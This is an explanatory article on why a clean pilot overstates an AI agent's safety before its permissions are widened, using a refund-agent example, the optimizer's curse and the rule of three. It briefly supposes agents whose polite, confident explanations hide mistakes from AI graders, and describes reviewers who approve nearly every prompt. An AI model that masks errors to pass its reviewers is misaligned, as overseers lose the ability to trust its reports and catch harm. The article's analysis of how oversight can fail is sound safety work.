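# Why early pilot success overstates safety when widening an AI agent's permissions

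## What does it mean to widen an AI agent's permissions after a pilot?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a similar definition. For example, an agent can pay a refund rather than just draft a reply about it, as a chatbot would. Organisations often introduce an agent through a pilot, a limited trial in which the agent is allowed to do little on its own or a person reviews its work closely. If the results look good, the organisation widens the agent's permissions, which means letting it do more without a person approving each action.

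A successful pilot is evidence that an agent is safe, but on average it overstates how safe the agent is, especially when the organisation tried several versions and kept the best one. Most of the reasons are statistical and would also apply to testing a drug or assessing a job applicant.

### The ladder of permissions

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate scales. It describes a data engineering agent at ExxonMobil, where the authors work, that scored high on capability but was given a lower level of autonomy. In this scheme, capability sets only the maximum level of autonomy. The organisation chooses a level within that limit based on the possible damage, whether someone can undo it, and who answers for it.

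The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, divides an agent's permissions into autonomy and authority. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal, and authority is whether it can read, write, execute, communicate or transact. An agent that plans its own research for an hour but can only read files has a lot of autonomy and little authority. One that moves money by following a narrow routine has more authority but less autonomy.

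For an agent that handles customer refunds, the permissions form a ladder:

| Permission | What the agent does | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looks up the order and the refund policy | Everything else |
| Propose | Recommends paying or refusing | Decides, and makes the payment |
| Act with approval | Prepares the payment and makes it once someone agrees | Approves every payment |
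| Act within limits | Pays refunds up to a set amount | Handles larger and odd cases, checks a sample |
| Act unattended | Pays any refund its instructions cover | Sets the policy, reads the logs |

Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Most recent versions have five levels but divide them differently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Zheng and colleagues' scale starts with a tool that works only when someone calls it, moves through advice and supervised action to an agent that pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and ends with an agent that has delegated authority. They expect most applications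 to stay on the lowest three levels.

The important step in their scheme is from advice to action. A bad recommendation does harm only if a person follows it, whereas a bad action takes effect directly. They therefore want every action at the supervised level to be approved by a person, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. They argue that an agent that commits code to a version-controlled repository meets this condition, but one that sends control commands to a chemical plant does not.

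Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a series of permission modes that give it increasing freedom. According to Anthropic's documentation, plan mode lets the agent explore and propose changes but normally blocks edits to the user's code until the user approves the plan. In manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network access. Another mode lets it edit files inside the working folder without asking, and bypass mode skips nearly all checks. Auto mode is harder to place in this order because a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, so the user delegates both the actions and their approval.

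### Do people really widen permissions on a track record?

Organisations do widen AI agents' permissions after a pilot, and some have been advised to. The World Economic Forum's playbook recommends conservative settings at first release, then an "earned approach" in which authority grows only when evidence supports it and live operation looks stable. Each organisation sets its own thresholds.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Anthropic's study of how users supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the rise as users steadily coming to trust the agent more.

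Other factors could produce part of the same curve. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, so some people may have taken a while to set it up as they liked. The curve also sorts sessions by how experienced the user was, so anyone who had a bad time early and gave up is missing from its far end, a small example of the selection problem that also affects pilots.

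Experienced users kept watching the agent. They interrupted it in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving steps in advance to stepping in when something went wrong, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also have set harder tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff were giving more freedom to an agent that was improving. Widening permissions because of a good record is therefore not foolish, but people give that record too much weight.

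Later in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* again justifies the change with a track record, reporting that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. It also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become a habit. An approval rate that high would result from an agent that is nearly always right, but also from reviewers who have stopped checking. An organisation that counts approvals in its pilot, and not harmful actions, cannot tell which explanation is correct.

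For organisations in general, the only evidence comes from surveys, which measure different things. In one, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said that AI in their organisation now decides or does things that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The survey comes from Illumio, a security company with an interest in the subject (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). It shows that most of these organisations removed a sign-off somewhere, but not that 70% let their agents work without any sign-off.

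A larger survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covered 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that, depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their team's systems could work within set rules without routine checks, or complete a process without anyone's approval. These figures reflect what managers believe their own teams run.

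By contrast, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* that 77% of respondents to a survey on IT operations said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. In the *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* from ISACA, the professional association for IT audit and governance, 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said humans review selected actions afterwards, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

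The answers are compatible, because one company can let an agent reset passwords on its own and still require human approval before it acts on a production server. Most large companies have probably let some AI system act without approval of each action, and many of them probably don't allow this for other tasks.

None of these figures shows how often a good pilot was the reason. Sometimes an agent starts with broad access, and the plan is to narrow it later. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations tend to leave a new agent's access loose because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Only 49% of respondents to the Illumio survey said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest would struggle to compute an incident rate from live operation.

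In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. According to the announcement, the document gives first priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development", because current models can behave harmfully as a result of mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited grasp of context. That wording leaves room for a different arrangement later, but the announcement does not specify what record or test would end the phase.

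### What a pilot measures

A pilot produces a count. The organisation decides in advance what it regards as a harmful action, or incident, and reviewers then record how many of the agent's actions were incidents. That share is the measured rate. The true rate is the share that would emerge in the long run, if the agent went on handling the same kind of work under the same conditions. Nobody ever observes the true rate directly. The two are related like this:

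measured rate = true rate + chance error

Suppose an agent's true incident rate is 2% and the pilot has 200 cases. The expected number of incidents is four, but the pilot might produce seven if it happens to draw difficult customers, or only one if it draws easy ones. The chance error is positive in the first case and negative in the second. If the organisation could repeat the pilot many times with fresh cases, these errors would average out to zero, which is why statisticians call the pilot's incident rate an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

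An unbiased incident rate is correct on average over many imagined pilots, but the organisation has only one. With a true rate of 2% and 200 independent cases, about four pilots in five would show between two and six incidents, or a measured rate of 1% to 3%. The measured rate is also unbiased only if the organisation settled on the agent before seeing its result and the reviewers recognise incidents when they see them. If reviewers miss a third of the incidents, the measured rate will be too low on average, and averaging over more pilots won't correct it.

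### The refund example

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to handle refund requests. It builds 20 versions that differ in their instructions and underlying model, and pilots each on 200 cases. All 20 have permission to act with approval, which means a reviewer checks every refund before any money moves. An incident is a refund that breaks the company's written policy, such as a second payment for the same order. It counts even if the reviewer stops it. For simplicity, the reviewers catch every incident. The company plans to choose the version with the lowest measured incident rate and let it pay refunds up to a set amount without approval.

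The versions are not equally safe. Their true incident rates average 2% and follow a Beta(2, 98) distribution, a standard way to describe how a set of percentages spreads out. The two numbers can be read as 2 incidents and 98 clean cases, which gives the average of 2 in 100. A larger total with the same proportion means the rates cluster more closely around the average, so Beta(20, 980) would also average 2% but with much less spread.

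With Beta(2, 98), about a quarter of versions have a true rate below 1%, around 40% are above the average of 2%, and about 9% are above 4%. A typical batch of 20 would therefore contain five quite safe versions and perhaps two bad ones. The standard deviation of the true rates, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, is 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the chance error in a pilot of 200 cases. Real differences between the versions are therefore only somewhat larger than the noise, and the company sees only the 20 measured rates, which combine both.

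A good record in this pilot can mislead the company in three ways. The version with the lowest measured incident rate probably ranked first partly by luck. Two hundred cases contain so few incidents that even a version nobody had selected could be considerably worse than it looked. And the true rate may change once the agent pays refunds without a reviewer.

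## Why does the agent with the best pilot tend to do worse afterwards?

Some agents do well in a pilot because they drew easy cases, and that luck won't last. An agent chosen for its good result will therefore do worse afterwards, on average, even if neither the agent nor the work changes. Statisticians call this shift back towards the average "regression to the mean". It affects even a single agent that has to pass a threshold, and it is usually larger when an organisation tries many agents and keeps the best.

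### A single agent that passes

Suppose one of the 20 refund agents had one incident in its 200 cases, a measured rate of 0.5%. An agent with a true rate of 1% would produce exactly one incident in about 27% of pilots, and so would an agent with a true rate of 0.2%. But agents with true rates near 1% are more than twice as common in this example as agents with rates near 0.2%, so this agent is more than twice as likely to be a 1% agent that got lucky as a 0.2% agent that got unlucky.

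The same reasoning over every possible true rate gives a simple formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the true rates across versions, and e the standard deviation of the chance error in a pilot. Then:

expected true rate = group mean + R × (measured rate − group mean)

R = s² / (s² + e²)

R is the reliability, the share of the variation among measured rates that comes from real differences between versions. Measured rates vary because the versions differ (variance s²) and because of chance (variance e²). These two sources are unrelated, so the variance of the measured rates is s² + e². Only the real differences move the true rate and the measured rate together, so the covariance of the two rates is s². The best straight-line prediction of the true rate from the measured rate has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the measured rate, so R = s² / (s² + e²).

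If R is 1, chance has no effect and the measured rate is the true rate. If R is 0, the pilot measured only luck, and the best guess for any version is the group mean, whatever its record. The straight line is exact when true values and errors are both normally distributed. It is also exact for the refund agents, with their Beta distribution and their counts of incidents, but it can be badly wrong when errors are occasionally enormous.

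For the refund agents, s is 1.39 percentage points and e is 0.99. Their squares are 1.94 and 0.97, so R is two-thirds. The version with one incident therefore has an expected true rate of 2% + ⅔ × (0.5% − 2%) = 1%. The company should expect two incidents in that version's next 200 cases instead of one, even though nothing has gone wrong with the agent.

By the same formula, a version that does badly in its pilot should do better afterwards. One with eight incidents has a measured rate of 4% but an expected true rate of 3.3%. If the company rewrites that version's instructions and pilots it again, the result will probably improve even if the rewrite had no effect, and the person who wrote the new instructions will probably get credit for the improvement.

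Reliability depends on the length of the pilot and on how much the candidates' true rates vary. In this example R is n / (n + 100), where n is the number of cases, so it is one-third for a pilot of 50 cases and eight-ninths for a pilot of 800. If the 20 versions were nearly copies of each other, with true rates that follow the much narrower Beta(20, 980), R would be only one-sixth at 200 cases. The version with one incident would have the same record as before, but its expected true rate would be 1.75%, because a good record among near-copies is mostly luck.

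Organisations usually set a threshold for passing a pilot. If the refund company passes every version with a measured incident rate of 1% or less, meaning at most two incidents, about 40% of versions would pass. Their measured rates would average 0.55%, but their true rates would average 1.03%, which is above the threshold.

Marks (2013) names this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. To satisfice is to accept an option because it is good enough, without looking for the best one. According to Marks, people systematically overvalue uncertain prospects when they choose them because their estimates exceed a positive threshold. Marks considers this the most general form of the problem. It can occur without rival candidates, so a company that builds one agent, pilots it once and promotes it for clearing the threshold is still exposed to it.

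### Why people seem to get worse after a promotion

Employers have the same problem when they promote staff. The Peter Principle, named after a 1969 book by Peter and Hull, is the claim that organisations promote people until they reach a job they do badly. Lazear (2004) argues in *The Peter Principle* that ability would appear to fall after promotion even if employers made every decision correctly.

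In Lazear's model, a worker's performance is the sum of lasting ability and a temporary part, which could be luck or an error in the employer's assessment. The employer sees only the sum. Workers who meet the standard for promotion tend to have both high ability and a favourable temporary part. In the next period the temporary part averages zero, so their performance tends to drop. Lazear's extreme example is a firm that promotes anyone who tosses three heads in a row, which one person in eight does. When the firm asks those people to toss three more times, seven out of eight do worse, because their first result was pure luck.

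An employer that understands this should usually raise the bar for promotion. In Lazear's numerical example, lasting ability and the temporary part both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so R is one-half. Workers are more productive in the harder job if their ability is above 2. An employer that promoted everyone who measured above 2 would wrongly promote many workers, because a worker who measures exactly 2 has an expected ability of only 1. The formula puts the right bar at 4, and Lazear's solution is 4.01. When Lazear reduces the standard deviation of the temporary part to 0.1, the bar falls to 2.08 (the formula gives 2.02), because luck then has little effect on the measurement.

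The higher bar excludes most of the workers who deserve promotion. In the noisy version of the example, about 2.3% of workers have the ability for the harder job, but only about 0.2% would measure above 4. Lazear's employer accepts this because bad promotions are the more common danger when few candidates are suited to the harder job. If more than half were suited to it, the employer should lower the bar instead.

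By the same reasoning, if the refund company wants versions with an expected true rate of at most 1%, which is better than the group average, it has to require a measured rate of at most 0.5%, or one incident. If it would accept an expected true rate of 3%, which is worse than average, it could allow a measured rate of up to 3.5%.

A longer trial also helps, because luck affects the result less. But Lazear finds that waiting sometimes gains little. In the noisy example, an employer that waits one more period and then learns everyone's ability perfectly gets an expected output of 3.004 per worker over the whole career, compared with 3.000 for an employer that decides early. Keeping able people in the easy job for longer cancels almost all the benefit. The gain from waiting is larger with more noise. It should also be larger for an AI agent whose mistakes could do serious damage, since the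 worst result of a bad promotion in Lazear's example is a less productive worker.

Performance can also fall after a promotion because people worked harder while it was at stake and then eased off. Lazear points out that the people who were turned down would also do worse afterwards if effort were the cause, but would improve if luck were the cause, because they had been unlucky before. An organisation can run this check on AI agents by piloting some of the rejected versions again. If the chosen version gets worse while the rejected ones get better, luck is enough to explain both changes. If they all get worse, the cases have probably become harder.

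Lazear also applies the model to skills that don't transfer from one job to the next, noting that good professors don't necessarily make good deans. An agent that does well when a reviewer checks every refund could likewise be worse at handling refunds alone.

Lazear's paper is mainly theory. It cites some data, such as a 1980 finding that workers' evaluation scores fell the longer they stayed in a job, but that could be because the best workers get promoted out of the job, so those who stay a long time are not a fair sample. The statistical argument doesn't depend on these data. It holds whenever an assessment involves some luck and people are promoted for doing well on it.

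### The best of many

Choosing the best of several candidates makes the pilot's overstatement of safety worse, because the organisation is likely to pick whichever candidate had the most luck. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

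The proof takes only a few lines. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it for values where higher is better, and for incident rates it runs as follows. Let W be the version with the lowest measured rate, which the company picks, and let B be the version that is truly safest. W and B may or may not be the same version. Then:

true(W) − measured(W) ≥ true(B) − measured(W) ≥ true(B) − measured(B)

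The left inequality holds because no version has a lower true rate than B, and the right one holds because no version has a lower measured rate than W. The last expression averages zero over many imagined pilots, because B is the same version whatever the pilots show and its measured rate is unbiased. The first expression, the amount by which the chosen version is worse than its record, must therefore average zero or more. It averages more than zero if another version sometimes has a lower measured rate than B by chance.

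The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased and that the choice is based on them, so it doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. But it doesn't show how large the disappointment will be.

Smith and Winkler began with three options that all have a true value of zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Since every true value is zero, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by an average of 0.85. For any three equally good options, this expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the error.

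It grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good options tried | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The values up to 10 are Smith and Winkler's, as Ben-Haim reproduces them. The last two follow from a formula in Cook (2026), *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, for the average distance between the highest and lowest of n normal draws. Half of that distance is how far the highest draw lies above the mean, on average.

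The disappointment grows more slowly with each added version, so a company can't avoid the problem by trying only a few. Picking the best of four equally good versions already produces more than half the disappointment of picking the best of 20. It's also easy to undercount the versions, because the count includes every one that somebody tried on the same kind of cases and dropped because the results looked poor, even if nobody thought of that as a pilot.

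### Real differences and shared errors

Equally good options are the worst case, because then the winner has nothing but luck to set it apart. When the options really differ, the best one often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were spaced evenly apart, but a fault in their simulation made the numbers in the original paper wrong. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler published new ones:

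| Distance between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment, original | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

In the original figures, the problem nearly disappears once the options are moderately different, but in the corrected ones it fades much more slowly. At a distance of 1, the decision-maker picks the right option almost three times out of four but should still expect a disappointment of more than half a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's notes, dated 12 years after the correction, still reprint the original, incorrect table.

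Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a general formula for candidates whose true values vary. The winner's expected overstatement is:

e × √(1 − R) × m

Here m is the value from the earlier table for equally good options, such as 1.87 for 20 candidates. The overstatement is largest when R is 0 and falls to zero as R rises to 1, slowly at first. At a reliability of 0.5, 71% of the worst-case overstatement remains, and at 0.9, about a third remains.

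Both results assume that each candidate has a separate error, but candidates often share some of it. If the refund company piloted all 20 versions in the same quiet week, easy customers would lower every measured rate by a similar amount. This shared error can't change which version comes first, so it adds nothing to the optimizer's curse.

Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options. Each is equally likely to look better or worse than it is by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good, and the decision-maker will pick one that does. If the errors always match, both options look too good half the time and too bad half the time, so the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

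That average covers many imagined decisions, but the company has only one quiet week. That week makes all 20 versions look safer than they are, including the chosen one, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Reviewers can also share errors, and those do affect the ranking if they favour particular versions. Suppose several AI models grade the pilot, and all tend to overlook mistakes that come with a polite, confident explanation. A version that writes such explanations will score well with every grader, so adding graders of the same kind won't help much.

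Arbuzov calculates an example with 20 equally good models on a leaderboard. With one judge, the winner's score is too high by 2.09 on a log-odds scale (which stretches probabilities so that they have no upper or lower limit). Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce this to 0.66. Ten judges whose tastes correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more of them could never bring it below 0.89. These figures come from assumed values, not measurements of real judges. Still, they suggest that a company with a fixed budget for judges should spend it on different kinds of judge before it buys more of the same.

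### What happens to the 20 refund agents

The refund company plans to pick the version with the lowest measured rate, and the lowest possible rate is zero. A version with true rate t gets through 200 cases without an incident with probability (1 − t)²⁰⁰. Averaged over the Beta(2, 98) distribution of true rates, this comes to:

(99 × 98) / (299 × 298) = 10.9%

A perfect record is therefore fairly unusual for any one version. But the chance that each of the 20 versions has at least one incident is 0.891²⁰, or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one version has a perfect record. On average about two will, and the company would need another way to choose between them.

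A version with a perfect pilot record has an expected true incident rate of 2% + ⅔ × (0% − 2%) = 0.67%, so the company should expect about 67 incidents in the next 10,000 refunds, despite having seen none in the pilot. This assumes that the agent keeps doing the same work under the same conditions. The increase therefore comes entirely from the version having been lucky in the pilot, and not from customers learning to exploit the agent or from the loss of the reviewer.

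The expected true rate would still be 0.67% if the company had piloted only one version and that version happened to have a perfect record. Once the company has accounted for the measured result and the group the version came from, the number of other versions it tried doesn't affect the expected rate. The optimizer's curse grows with the number of candidates because trying more versions makes an extreme result more likely. A single version has a one-in-nine chance of a perfect record, while the company should expect the best of 20 to have one.

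Averaged over everything that could happen in the pilot, including the 10% of cases without a perfect record, the effect of the number of versions is:

| Versions piloted | Average measured rate of the chosen version | Average true rate of the chosen version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.57% | 1.04% | 0.48 points |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.70% | 0.65 points |
| 100 | 0.00% | 0.67% | 0.67 points |

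Trying more versions makes the chosen one safer, up to a point. Going from one version to four cuts its average true rate almost in half, and going to 20 cuts it by another third. Adding more versions after that helps very little. With 100 versions, about 11 would have perfect records, and a pilot of 200 cases is too short to show which of them is safest. A company at that stage would benefit more from longer pilots than from more versions.

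The gap also stops growing, because a measured rate can't go below zero. Arbuzov's formula assumes normal distributions, which have no lower limit. For 20 versions, it gives a gap of 1.06 points instead of 0.65 and puts the winner's measured rate below zero. When incident rates are low, a company should work with incident counts rather than the normal approximation.

Choosing the version with the best pilot improves safety only if the versions really differ. If all 20 had a true incident rate of exactly 2%, the best pilot would still show fewer than one incident on average, a measured rate of about 0.4%. That would look like an excellent result, but the chosen version would be no safer than the others.

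### Is it still right to choose the best?

The company has to pick some version, and the one with the best record is the most sensible pick. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) makes the general point that the decision-maker isn't choosing badly, but a naive estimate of what the choice is worth will be too optimistic.

That is correct as long as all the pilots are equally noisy, because the formula then moves each measured rate towards the group mean by the same proportion. The rates get closer together but stay in the same order, so the version with the best pilot still has the lowest expected true rate.

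Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the quality of a choice from the accuracy of its estimated value. They measure the quality of the choice by regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. Regret depends only on which option someone picks, so overestimating that option's value doesn't increase it. In their simulations of A/B tests, which companies use to compare versions of a product, picking the option with the highest result kept regret lowest, except when all the options were equal and the choice made no difference.

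They also show how regret and overstatement fit together, which the refund example illustrates. On average, the safest of the 20 versions has a true rate of 0.32% and the version the company chooses has a true rate of 0.70%, so the regret is 0.38 points. The chosen version's measured rate averages 0.05%, which is 0.27 points lower than even the safest version's true rate. These two differences add up to the 0.65-point gap in the table, so more than half of the gap comes from choosing a version that isn't the safest.

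Even so, the company did better by choosing on pilot results than by picking a version at random, which would have given a true rate of 2% on average. It achieved about three-quarters of the improvement it could have made with perfect knowledge.

The company also has to decide whether the version it chooses is safe enough to pay refunds without approval, which depends on the version's estimated incident rate. Suppose the highest rate it can accept is 0.5%. A version with a perfect record appears to pass easily, but its expected true rate of 0.67% is over the limit. The company would then have chosen the right version but given it a permission too early, because no version has yet been shown to meet the limit. Berman and colleagues describe a similar situation in business experiments, where a company with a well-tested existing product must know how much better the winner is before it can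 tell whether switching is worth the cost.

When some pilots are noisier than others, picking the agent with the best pilot can even mean picking the wrong agent. Short pilots produce more extreme results than long ones, so they tend to fill the top and bottom of any ranking. Suppose the company gave ten of its versions 50 cases each and the other ten 800 cases each. On average, more than four of the short pilots would end with a perfect record, while there would be only about a one-in-nine chance that any of the long ones did. The winner would nearly always come from the short pilots, even though neither group is safer.

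Suppose one version had no incidents in 50 cases and another had four in 800. The measured rates are 0% and 0.5%, so the version with the short pilot ranks first. But its reliability is only one-third, so its expected true rate is 1.33%. The version with the long pilot has a reliability of eight-ninths and an expected true rate of 0.67%. If the company picks the version with the better record, it should expect twice as many incidents as it would with the other.

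Arbuzov gives a more extreme example from auctions. Ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, and one knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same logic, if ten agents are equally safe and one has had such a long pilot that its measured rate is exactly right, that agent will almost never come first. Organisations can easily create this situation unintentionally, for example by comparing an agent that has been in use for a year with a new version that has had a good first week.

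## What does a pilot without a single incident show?

A pilot without incidents shows that an agent's true incident rate is probably not high. A longer pilot can rule out lower rates, and one with 200 cases can rule out only rates above about 1.5%. Agents with lower rates, including some the refund company would consider unsafe, often get through 200 cases without an incident.

### How much a clean record rules out

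As before, an agent with true rate ε has a chance of (1 − ε)^N of getting through N independent actions without an incident. If ε is high, a clean record would be a remarkable coincidence, and the organisation can dismiss that value of ε. The usual cut-off for a remarkable coincidence, δ, is 5%, which gives 95% confidence. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open is the solution of:

(1 − ε)^N = δ

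Solving for N gives the number of clean actions needed to rule out a given rate:

N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The highest rate that the pilot doesn't rule out is therefore roughly 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this formula to the common rule that an agent may act unattended after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs leave open a failure rate as high as 25.9%, because an agent that fails that often still has a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. They propose choosing a tolerable failure rate for each kind of action and working out the number of clean runs from that:

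| Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Actions they would put at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Reading files, writing documentation and tests |
| 5% | 59 | Ordinary shell commands |
| 2% | 149 | Changes to business logic, merging code |
| 0.5% | 598 | None (an illustration of a stricter limit) |
| 0% | No number is enough | Deployments, use of credentials, destructive commands |

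The formula determines the numbers of runs, but the tolerable rates are judgements, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

In the refund example, a version with no incidents in 200 cases could still have a true incident rate of up to 1.49%. A version with a true rate of 1% would have a 13% chance of completing the pilot without an incident, and one with a true rate of 0.5% would have a 37% chance. If the company can accept a rate of at most 0.5%, it would need 598 cases without an incident, about three times as many as it ran.

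Even the 1.5% limit applies only to a version the company chose before the pilot. If all 20 versions had a true rate of 1.5%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had a perfect record, and the company would pick that one. The company can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of versions, so that each has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. A perfect record among 20 versions then rules out only rates above about 3%, which is higher than the average version's rate.

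### The chance that the next action goes wrong

The 25.9% figure is the highest failure rate that ten clean runs can't rule out, not the chance that the eleventh action fails. The agent's actual rate may be far lower. To forecast the next action, the organisation also needs a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible failure rate was before the pilot.

Taneja and Weber use a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every incident rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to starting with one imaginary incident and one imaginary clean run. Adding ten clean runs gives one incident in 12 runs, so the chance of an incident on the next run is 1 in 12, or about 8%. After N clean runs, the chance is 1/(N + 2).

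For 200 clean cases, this gives a chance of 0.5%. But the refund versions follow Beta(2, 98), and under that prior the chance is 0.67%, as shown in the previous section. The uniform prior gives a lower chance of failure even though its average failure rate before the pilot is 50%. It does so because it makes a nearly perfect agent as likely as any other, whereas very few of the refund versions are nearly perfect. A prior that looks cautious can therefore underestimate the risk after a clean pilot.

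### From one action to thousands

A low incident rate per action can still cause many incidents over many actions. If each action independently has probability ε of causing an incident, the probability of at least one incident in n actions is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a rate of 0.5%, an agent taking 1,000 unattended actions will have five failures on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

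An organisation with a limit on total failures can work backwards from it to the length of pilot it needs. Suppose the refund company wants at most a 5% chance of any incident in its first 1,000 unattended refunds. The true incident rate would have to be no more than about 0.005%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take around 58,000 refunds without an incident. Few companies would run a pilot that long for refunds, so in practice the company has to accept some incidents and decide how many.

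Errors also add up when an organisation judges many permissions at once. If it judges 100 permissions at 95% confidence each, Taneja and Weber expect about five wrong grants and a 99.4% chance of at least one. This calculation applies when all 100 permissions are right at the edge of being too risky, so that about five pass by luck and no others are granted. If most of the permissions are comfortably safe, there will be fewer wrong grants, hidden among many correct ones.

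Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If the count restarts after each failure, an agent that fails 5% of the time would eventually produce the 59 clean runs in a row that are supposed to rule out a 5% failure rate. Doing so would take an average of 392 approvals.

The formula also counts every incident equally, whatever the damage. Suppose one refund in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the company $20,000. That adds an average of $20 per refund, yet a pilot of 200 refunds would have an 82% chance of missing the problem. Taneja and Weber account for severity by setting the tolerable rate for the most dangerous actions to zero, because a clean record doesn't make those actions possible to undo.

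### How many independent cases are there?

The formula treats each case as a separate piece of evidence, but cases in a pilot often resemble each other. If 50 customers ask for refunds because of the same delayed delivery, an agent that handles one of them correctly will probably handle most of them correctly. Fifty clean cases of this kind are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than 50 unrelated ones.

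Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group of similar cases and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to several collections of agent runs. One collection had 520 runs of agents working in a computer terminal, but these were repeated attempts at only 13 tasks. The correlation between outcomes on the same task was 0.43, so the 520 runs carried about as much information as 30 independent runs.

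Gan and colleagues also tested a statistical guarantee that does not account for the correlation. It was supposed to keep the error rate of an AI judge, which decides whether agents completed their tasks, below a chosen limit with 95% confidence. For a set of simple web tasks with a correlation of 0.80, the standard method let the judge decide 98% of the runs without a person. When the researchers redrew the sample of tasks many times, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the samples, instead of at most 5%. They could not reproduce the failure in simulations where they knew the right answer, so it may be confined to data with few tasks and many attempts at each.

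If the refund company's 200 cases came from 40 situations with five customers each, and outcomes within a situation had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 67 independent cases. A perfect record would rule out only incident rates above roughly 4.4%. A company with no incidents can't estimate the correlation from its own record, because every outcome is the same. It has to judge how varied the cases were by looking at them.

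### Success once and success every time

Many pilots and benchmarks give an agent each task only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single attempt hides. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout.

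The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, or 16 correct answers in total, the average for these five fell to 86%. Small gaps between models also became large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

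Some drop is inevitable when a model must give 16 correct answers instead of one. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right in only about 60% of the families. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

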